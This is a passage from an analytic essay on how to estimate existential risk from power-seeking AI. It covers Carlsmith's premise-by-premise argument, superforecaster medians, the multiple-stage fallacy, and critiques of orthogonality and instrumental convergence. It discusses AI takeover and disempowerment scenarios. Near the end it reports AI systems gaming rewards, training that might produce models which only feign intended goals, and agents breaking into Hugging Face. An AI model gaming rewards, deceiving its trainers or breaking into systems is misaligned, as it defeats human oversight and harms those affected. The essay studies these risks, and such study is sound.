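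An anonymous computer scientist gave premise 6 a probability well under 0.1%. Taken literally, that means the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would almost certainly not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's spreadsheet marks the answer as a possible misreading. The reviewer may have given the probability of the whole sequence, which would count their doubts about the earlier premises twice.

Reviewers also disagreed about how many premises there should be. Garfinkel found premises 4 and 5 hard to judge separately, because a trillion dollars of damage could mean anything from a pandemic to a policy that slows economic growth. He would have preferred to estimate the probability of disempowerment directly. Nanda wanted to add warning shots as a separate step.

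Lifland's 30% estimate covers only the scenarios in Carlsmith's six premises. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 35% to 40%. He also objected to the way the premises divide up the risk, writing in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this division might make everyone's estimates too low.

### What the superforecasters said

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have the report reviewed by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The FTX Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

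In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the questions separately. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their forecasts, and other superforecasters joined in. After a final round of updates in May 2023, it took the median, or middle value, of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Median of separate forecasts, 2022 | Final median, May 2023 |
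|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares Carlsmith's original probabilities with the superforecasters' final medians. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. They thought it more likely that safe systems would be much harder to build, but less likely that this would lead to disaster.

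The largest difference is over disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. Multiplying their final medians for the first four premises gives a 10% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's figures give 13.5%. On these numbers, the two sides nearly agree about whether such a failure will happen and disagree mainly about whether people can contain it.

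The superforecasters behind these medians also disagreed a lot with one another. In the separate forecasts, the answers for disempowerment ran from 0% to 70%. Three superforecasters clearly put the overall risk above Carlsmith's 5%, at 7.7%, 12% and 15%. Another wrote "20% or around 0%".

A few forecasters seem to have misunderstood the conditional questions. One gave 15% for disempowerment, 10% for catastrophe and 15% for the whole sequence, although their six figures multiply to only 0.4%. The matching 15% answers suggest that this forecaster had not assumed the earlier premises when judging disempowerment.

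### Why the medians don't multiply

The group's final medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, compared with its overall figure of 1%. The medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, so even if the first three were certain, the product would be half the overall figure.

This doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake, because the median forecaster on one question may be a different person from the median forecaster on another. Take three people judging two premises:

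| | First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Cal | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |

Each person has multiplied correctly, but the medians for the two premises multiply to 4%, while the median of the three products is 9%. If Cal had given 80% for both premises, the medians would have multiplied to 64%, and the median product would still have been 9%.

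In 2022 the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%, three times their median overall figure of 0.3%. In 2023 the product was a fifth of the overall figure. These gaps could also come partly from forecasters whose overall answers didn't match their answers on the premises. Either way, the medians together don't describe any one person's view, so the 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure is only a rough guide to what the group thought.

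### The 6% answer

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters when AGI would exist. Their median probabilities were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 the loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future.

The 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, while the overall figure of 1% is not. The group thought AGI had only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so if all of the 1% came from scenarios with AGI by then, it would correspond to 2.5% given AGI. The 6% also covers another 130 years and doesn't require all of Carlsmith's premises, which could explain the rest of the gap. The superforecasters may also have given a higher answer because the question was not split into steps, and the medians can't show which explanation is right.

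The group gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. Carlsmith points out that these answers are technically consistent, because the two thresholds are defined differently, but he questions whether they are different enough to justify such a gap.

### Why Carlsmith changed his mind only somewhat

Carlsmith said the project had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but that he had not moved far towards the superforecasters' view. Comparing their 1% with his original 5% understates the disagreement, because by then he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

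He gave three main reasons. He had not found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive. Without persuasive arguments, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was even less inclined to defer to them on premise 6, which he considers largely a matter of ethics.

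Carlsmith accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower numbers had to reduce it at least a little. The size of the reduction depends on what he had expected. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters will give a lower number. If higher or similar numbers would have raised her estimate to 13%, lower ones should reduce it only to 9%, because 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 9 = 10. Carlsmith had not written down a prediction, but he thinks he would have expected the superforecasters' numbers to be lower than his.

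That is a good reason for a small change if he remembers his expectations correctly. His point about the written arguments is weaker, as he partly acknowledges in a footnote. He suspects that much of the disagreement is about how to weigh each consideration, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in doing this. If so, their written arguments might look familiar and unpersuasive to him even if their numbers were better than his.

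## Does multiplying premises bias the estimate?

When Good Judgment asked superforecasters a single question about losing control of AGI, their median was 6%. When it asked about Carlsmith's six premises, the overall median was 1%. The questions differed in several ways, but critics of the premise-by-premise format would have expected a gap in that direction. They accept the chain rule, which is a theorem, but doubt that people put the right probabilities into it or that a catastrophe requires every premise.

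### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put that chance at 75%. This is the main example in *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found. The article describes three errors that can make the final estimate too small.

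One source of bias is failing to condition on the earlier stages. Suppose a commentator thinks Trump is equally likely to be a strong candidate, who has a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages to the nomination, or a weak one, who has a 10% chance. She gives him a 50% chance of passing any given stage, before knowing how he did in the others, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But her probability that he wins the nomination should be about 27%, because a strong candidate passes all six stages more than half the time. If Trump passes the first four, she should be almost certain that he is strong and give him about an 81% chance of passing the last two.

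As Arbital says, Silver certainly knew about conditional probability. The article suggests that people who know the rule still adjust their estimates too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds much less than watching him do it.

Another error is avoiding credences near 100%. If the evidence supports 98% for each of six stages, the product is 89%, but a forecaster who writes 90% for each out of modesty gets 53%. Readers who have learned about overconfidence may be especially prone to this.

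The third mistake is ignoring other routes to the outcome. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that he never faced the sixth, a convention fight.

The example is weaker evidence against multiplication than it looks. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that Silver's first estimate may have been reasonable. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. But a rival forecaster, in Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, thought Trump had become recognisable as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. On that account, Silver's site went wrong partly by sticking to its theory as the evidence changed.

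Yudkowsky concluded that the whole approach is "a doomed methodology". His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each guess conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw only one likely route to revival. He hadn't been looking for reasons to reject cryonics, either. He wanted it to work, and before doing the calculation he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up.

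Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed. But he pointed out that businesses often use this method to predict how many people will complete a process with several steps, and that it works better than guessing the final rate. That is a fair defence of multiplication, but these businesses can measure the success rate at step four among people who have already completed the first three. People estimating AI risk have to imagine the earlier steps succeeding, because they have no data from worlds in which misaligned AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage.

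### Does catastrophe or survival need many things to go right?

Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He wrote that if people try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* premises, their answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

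Carlsmith's estimate fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%, when he cut the number of premises from six to three. If the number of premises had determined the answer, the estimate should have become about eight times as high. This is only weak evidence against Soares's charge, because Carlsmith already knew his first total when he wrote the shorter version.

Soares found a milder version of the effect in his own numbers. His credences for the three-premise version multiplied to 77%, but when he quickly gave credences for all six premises, rounded to the nearest 5%, they multiplied to 69%. In the short version he had given 95% to a single premise covering everything from deployment to catastrophe. The six-premise version splits that premise into three, to which he gave 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 90%.

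Soares also objected to the structure of the argument, and this objection would apply even if people gave honest credences. Carlsmith's list treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, but Soares thinks that better describes survival. For illustration, he supposed that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers.

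The estimate depends heavily on whether catastrophe or survival is assumed to require every stage. If six stages each have a conditional probability of 80%, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The probability of catastrophe is then 26% if catastrophe requires all six, and 74% if survival does.

Carlsmith's positive version of the argument did not reassure Soares, because it has the same bias as the original. Any one of its good outcomes is enough for survival, so middling credences push the probability of survival up towards 63 in 64. Soares wanted Carlsmith to compare a list of everything catastrophe requires with a list of everything survival requires.

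If an outcome requires several conditions, its probability can't be higher than the probability that all of them hold. If catastrophe requires all of Carlsmith's premises, his credences make it at most about 5% likely. If survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, the illustrative credences make it at most 22.5% likely. But the probabilities of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100% (setting aside other kinds of catastrophe), and these maximums add up to only about 27.5%. Anyone who finds both lists plausible must therefore be accepting a credence that is too low, or treating a condition as necessary when it isn't.

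Carlsmith thought Soares's list had the second problem. He replied that humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that researchers who weren't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

Soares could say the same about Carlsmith's list, a possibility Carlsmith considered. He thought nearly every story of catastrophe involved something like his last three premises. The main exceptions he could think of were cases without strong incentives to build the systems, or where alignment was easy and people still got it wrong. He doubted that these made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, including them would only double his estimate to about 10%. Most of the gap between his 5% and Soares's 77% must therefore come from their credences rather than the missing routes.

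Lifland made a related objection in his own review. He compared the future of AI to a strategy board game, in which good players look for positions that will almost guarantee a win. For AI, that position would be a stable state in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. He worried that readers of Carlsmith's premises would consider whether one particular system, or set of systems, will cause a disaster, and forget how many developers there may be. Suppose there are 20 developers, each with an independent 95% chance of staying safe. A reader who considers only one will put the risk at 5%, but the chance that at least one fails is 64%.

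Carlsmith agreed that it matters how likely humanity is to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought asking about good futures in general was too broad for his report, because it would bring in human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

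### Carlsmith's defence of splitting

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some claims really are conjunctive. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone judging this prediction should consider each part. Overly specific forecasts about technology can have the same weakness less obviously, and refusing to split them up can hide how much they assume.

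He thought it took "discriminating taste" to divide an argument so that it shows all the conjunctions it really contains and no more. If one underlying fact makes several premises more likely, that fact should be a premise too. For example, a forecaster could have asked directly whether Trump was an effective campaigner, while allowing that he might win even if he wasn't.

Carlsmith suggested a few facts that might play this role for AI, including sudden progress, a generally incompetent response from society, and Yudkowsky being generally right. But he saw little reason to expect some of the premises to be linked. For example, how hard alignment is doesn't seem to depend on when people build AGI. He also thought that any argument for catastrophe needs at least two separate claims, that AI will arrive and that everyone will die as a result, and that three claims was close to the minimum.

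Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model with one that Soares published in 2022, in which any one of several conditions can cause a catastrophe, so survival requires all of them to be absent. The two men therefore disagree about AI as well as about method. Carlsmith's list is a natural one if a dangerous system is an unusual product that many people would have to mishandle, but Soares's is better if any powerful system is dangerous by default, whoever builds it.

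### What psychology experiments predict

In a study published in 1973 by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from bags, with each marble put back after it was drawn. Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on a single red from a bag that was half red (a 50% chance). Most also preferred that single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance). They overestimated the chance of the conjunctive event, in which every draw had to be red, and underestimated the chance of the disjunctive event, in which at least one did.

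Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) reported a different effect, which they called unpacking, where splitting an outcome into cases made it seem more likely. When they asked people for the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

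These findings suggest that different ways of asking about AI will produce different errors:

| What people judge | Likely effect on their estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| One detailed story of an AI takeover, as a whole | Too high, because people overestimate conjunctions |
| Each stage of that story, with the results multiplied | Lower, and possibly too low if they avoid high credences or forget the earlier stages |
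| Several separate ways a catastrophe could happen | Higher than if they judged "catastrophe" as a whole |
| Several separate ways humanity could survive | Lower than if they judged "survival" as a whole |

Bar-Hillel's result is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint. The people in the study could work out the chance of drawing each marble but combined those chances wrongly, and multiplication corrects that mistake. Yudkowsky's complaint is mainly about the credences that people multiply, which forecasters can't work out for AI by counting, as they could with marbles. So splitting a prediction into stages may remove one error and introduce another. Some forecasters split predictions deliberately, and one of them, commenting on Carlsmith's report, said it helps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The experiments can't show which error is larger for AI, since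 they were about marbles and causes of death.

### Averaging people who disagree

Averaging several people's credences in each premise before multiplying can introduce a further bias, even if each person reasons perfectly. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of six premises and another gives 30% to each. The first expert's product is 53% and the second's is 0.07%, so the average of their products is 27%. But if we average their credences first, each premise gets 60%, and the product is 5%.

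The second method gives the average result you would get by inventing experts who take each answer at random from one of the two real ones. Only two of the 64 possible combinations of answers match a real expert. In the other 62, at least one low answer from the less pessimistic expert lowers the product of the pessimist's high ones. The two methods agree if people's opinions on different premises are unrelated, but people who think one premise is likely often think the others are too.

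### Froolow's simulation

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) builds a forecast from invented experts of this kind. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, wrote the essay for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund. He surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but they dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that someone had invented AGI. He also added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task.

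| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 73% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 63% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85% |
| The damage grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57% |
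| This is an existential catastrophe | 87% |
| **Product of the averages** | **19%** |
| **Average answer to one direct question about the whole outcome** | **23%** |

The last two rows are some evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy. Going through the steps lowered the group's estimate by about a fifth, which is far from Soares's 1 in 64. The test is weak because the same people answered both kinds of question and could have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

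Bates thought both figures were misleading because they didn't reflect how uncertain people were about each step. He borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why people see no signs of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers to get one possible level of risk. It repeated this 5,000 times.

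About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher, because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% wouldn't raise the product. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. His headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this for two probabilities, you convert them to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root and convert the result back into a probability.

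Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average if the results describe worlds we might be living in. If your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, your overall chance is 25%, so you should accept a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, which would lead you to reject it.

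One reader showed that the headline estimate was inconsistent with the simulation. About 7.6% of the simulated results put the risk above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance that the risk is that high, the overall risk must be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, even if the risk is zero in every other case. That is already above the headline estimate. The ordinary average of the simulated results was 9.65%, six times the headline estimate.

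Bates replied that there were reasonable arguments for either average, but his main point was about the spread. He imagined a buyer who hears that a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if someone else did. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do. Similarly, Bates wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

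This is good advice if the spread in the survey reflects an unknown fact about the world, but the spread may only reflect disagreement between people. Another reader imagined two respondents who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss, and the other thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second believes there is something to find out now, but both give the same answer in the survey.

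The most serious problem is that the simulation mixes answers from different respondents. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, which is roughly eleven times his headline figure and close to the 19% he started with. Most of the apparent discovery therefore came from mixing the answers and choosing the geometric mean. Bates called correlation between the steps the best argument against his method, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to invalidate it.

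The result also depends on a few very low answers. When Bates followed a reader's suggestion and removed extreme answers, including the lowest 10%, the headline estimate rose to about 7%. Another reader pointed out that if you replace the survey answers with random numbers between 10% and 90%, six of them multiply to about 1.6% on average, so people who know nothing about AI could produce an estimate that small.

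Another problem is that worlds that fail Bates's additional step are still dangerous, because in them somebody tells an AGI to do something catastrophic. His figures leave out that danger because the contest asked about AGI that nobody controls, so even a correct 1.6% would not have been the total risk from AI.

### Ten steps to AGI, or four ways to survive

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used a longer list to estimate when AGI will arrive. They defined transformative AGI as, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, then multiplied these to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

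The first two of their ten steps are inventing the algorithms for AGI (60%) and finding a way for it to learn faster than people do (40%). The next three are running costs low enough to compete with human workers (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%), and a huge expansion of chip and power production (46%). The last five are avoiding delays from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depressions (95%).

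"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to reach an estimate of 0.4%. The number of steps doesn't fully explain this low figure, since removing the last five would raise it only to 1.1%. The step about running costs matters more, because treating it as certain would raise the estimate to 2.5%.

A better objection is that success in software would make the hardware steps easier. If AGI can learn faster than people, it could help engineers design cheaper chips and better robots. Someone who accepts this might raise the three hardware steps to 60%, 80% and 70%, bringing the total to about 3%. That is more than seven times the original estimate but still low, so a critic who expects AGI by 2043 has to dispute the software steps as well.

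Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress that expensive superhuman AGI, or cheap AGI that is good at only some tasks, would fall far short of their definition. Such systems could still be dangerous, and many would count as APS systems in Carlsmith's argument. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate could therefore be right even if Carlsmith's first premise came true well before 2043.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025) lists four ways humanity could survive, such as a ban on AI research, and any one of them is enough.

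A sceptical reader may reach very different estimates of the risk from this list and from Carlsmith's six premises. Suppose she distrusts any specific story about the future and gives each one 20%. On Carlsmith's list, six answers of 20% put the risk below 0.01%. On the list of survival stories, each answer assumes that the earlier stories have failed, and catastrophe requires all four to fail, so four answers of 20% put the risk at 41%. Unpacking may partly offset this difference, since seeing four ways to survive could make readers more hopeful than a single question would.

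Soares's objection applies to the survival stories too, because each may also depend on several things all happening. A ban, for example, has to be agreed and then last. If it has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 36% chance of surviving for 50 years. A reader who gives the ban a high probability because governments might well agree to one has left out the chance that it later collapses.

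### Checks that reduce the bias

An easy check is to estimate the outcome directly before looking at the premises, and then compare that estimate with the product. Either could be wrong. If someone's direct estimate is 20% and the product is 2%, a vivid story may have led them to estimate too high, or their credences in the premises may be too low. Merging two premises or splitting one can help them tell which. The product should stay the same if the premises still cover the same scenarios, so if it falls with every split, their credences are probably too low.

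Forecasters can also make conditioning easier by naming a common cause and working through each case separately. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be sudden. If it is, she thinks a major failure is 90% likely, and that such a failure would be 90% likely to disempower humanity. If progress is gradual, she puts these at 30% and 20%. Her total is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 29%. If she had averaged each premise over the two cases before multiplying, she would have got 48% and 41%, and a total of only 20%, because she would have ignored that a major failure makes it more likely that progress was sudden.

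To test the argument's structure, she can compare what must happen for people to survive with what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, as Soares suggested. She should also give a separate probability to the routes to catastrophe that her premises don't cover, as Carlsmith did when he added a percentage point or two.

Groups should multiply each person's answers before averaging across people, and publish the individual answers. Otherwise readers can't tell whether 5% is everyone's estimate or a combination of one person's 53% and another's near-zero estimate.

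## Which logical faults does the format expose?

Numbering an argument's premises lets readers check whether they lead to the conclusion before deciding whether any of them is true. Critics of the case for AI risk have found claims missing between premises, words that seem to change meaning, and premises defended only in a form too weak for the argument. Arguments on the other side have similar faults.

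### Missing steps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarised the case for AI risk as she knew it from her reading and from "countless conversations". By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In shortened form, her outline is:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
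3. If most of those systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

She lists fifteen gaps in this argument. She suspects that people could fill some of them, but she doesn't know what with.

For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. Logicians do something similar when they show that an argument is invalid by describing a case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Her descriptions also help readers judge a probabilistic argument, because readers can ask how likely such a world is and whether ours is starting to resemble it.

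One gap Grace points out is that although most goals give an agent some reason to want more control, that reason may be tiny compared with the effort of taking over. For example, she would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help her find it, but that would take far too much effort to be worth considering. She describes a world where this gap matters, in which some AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People there buy incredible amounts from Amazon and wonder if it is too much, but murdering all humans never looks like the systems' best strategy.

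Suppose a system can get 100 units of whatever it wants by ordinary means, while a takeover would bring it 1,000 units if it worked and nothing if it failed. With a 5% chance of success, the takeover is worth 50 units on average, so the system does better by leaving humanity in charge. With a 20% chance, it is worth 200 units and becomes the better option. The natural reply to Grace is that more capable systems will have better odds, but those odds also depend on how well people can defend themselves at the time, with AI tools of their own, so improvements in AI won't necessarily make a takeover worthwhile.

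Another gap is how bad slightly wrong goals would be. Because people's values differ, Grace treats human values as a region, and an AI system that learns from human examples might land inside it or close by. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because a future designed without one component, such as a dislike of boredom, might consist of the same perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet AI systems that have learned to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. If this gap matters, someone who heard a set of intentions couldn't guess whether they were an AI's or a person's.

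Grace herself raises the best reply, which is that training might produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goal and really has a different one, in which case its values could be almost anything. A commenter on her post added that values, unlike faces, aren't visible, so an AI system would have to infer them from behaviour, which includes people's mistakes. Whether the gap matters therefore depends partly on whether training tends to produce deceptive systems. Garfinkel's exchange with Carlsmith ended on the same question.

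Grace also tests the whole argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals, their goals differ from those of humanity in general, and they can do things far beyond any individual's abilities. The same three steps would suggest that corporations will ruin the future, but most people don't consider them an existential threat. The teacher who asked Chalmers about a "teaching explosion" used the same kind of test.

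A defender of the AI argument can say that corporations consist of people, who rein them in, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace replies that if these differences matter, the original argument should mention them. Adding them as premises seems to answer the comparison with corporations, but the defender then has to show that AI systems will be intelligent and coherent enough to be so dangerous, and that people won't be able to rein them in.

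Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, say in general terms that existing work already answers Grace's points or that the points no longer apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Grace concluded, without claiming to have refuted the case, that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but that she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

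### Words that change meaning

"Goal-directed" may not mean the same thing in steps 1 and 2 of Grace's outline. Customers want systems that can carry out a task without constant instructions, which supports step 1. But step 2 requires something closer to a system that takes every opportunity to advance its goal. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might reliably tidy the house without ever looking for a new way to make it tidier. If step 1 is true only of systems like this robot, it doesn't support step 2.

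Equivocation is the fault of using a word in different senses within one argument. For example, banks lend money, and the sides of a river are banks, but it doesn't follow that the sides of a river lend money. Both premises are true, but "bank" has a different meaning in each.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect the same fault in the use of "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

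1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. A system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal.

Conclusion: There is an existential risk to humanity from superintelligent AI.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the sort people have, but more of it. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. General intelligence seems to include the ability to question one's goals. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about it and decide to do something else, so perhaps a general superintelligence could too.

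Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful, and if both are about instrumental intelligence, they think premise 1 does. Programs like AlphaGo already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game and work out, say, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go is worthwhile.

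The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon within months, arguing in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would need some standard for "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. One exception would be if a more powerful AI system threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser changed its goal.

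This is a good answer to why the system would stop short of questioning its goal. It wouldn't have to stop, because it could consider the matter fully and still not care. But Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He also says that most of it would fail if three things were all true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act on them.

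The third is a strong form of moral internalism, which Yudkowsky had rejected in the first of his bundled premises for Caplan. It doesn't appear in Müller and Cannon's two-premise version. Their charge of equivocation therefore exposed an implicit premise that people can debate directly, that moral knowledge won't make a superintelligent system good. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) argues that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and that people who appeal to moral internalism to rule this out misunderstand what internalism implies.

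Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out. He points out that the conclusion is only about a risk, so it can still hold when there is some doubt about a premise. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the three conditions hold, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if they don't. The overall risk is then at least 7%. It could be higher, because the true morality might not favour human survival. If pleasure were all that mattered, for instance, a perfectly moral AI system might replace people with something that feels more of it.

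### Premises defended in a weaker form

Even if a superintelligent system could have any goal, bad goals might still be unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is theoretically possible, then use it as a stronger claim. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar fault in how people use instrumental convergence. He had given by far the lowest estimate of the risk among Carlsmith's reviewers, and this paper explains some of his reasons.

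He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- **Goal realisation:** Certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if successful, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

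Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. So the first claim can be true of him even though he doesn't pursue money by every available means. The second claim doesn't imply the third either, since most people pursue some money and power, but very few want to rule the world. He argues that the case for AI risk depends on the third claim, and that its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

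Thorstad examines two attempts to establish the third claim. The informal one starts from the prediction that people will deploy many misaligned AI systems. He agrees that some misalignment wouldn't be surprising, but even a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea counts as misaligned. Disempowering humanity would take a much worse fault. The system would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else enough to outweigh it.

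Defenders of the argument point to systems that have learned the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded one system for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests the keys were meant to open. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of failure the argument needs. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it said it wouldn't infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research.

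He is right that the examples are mild, but GPT-4o's answer shows only that it can predict what people want to hear. Häggström's paperclip maximiser could predict that too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are evidence that language models can act with less restraint than they express in conversation, though the break-in was much less extreme than trying to disempower humanity.

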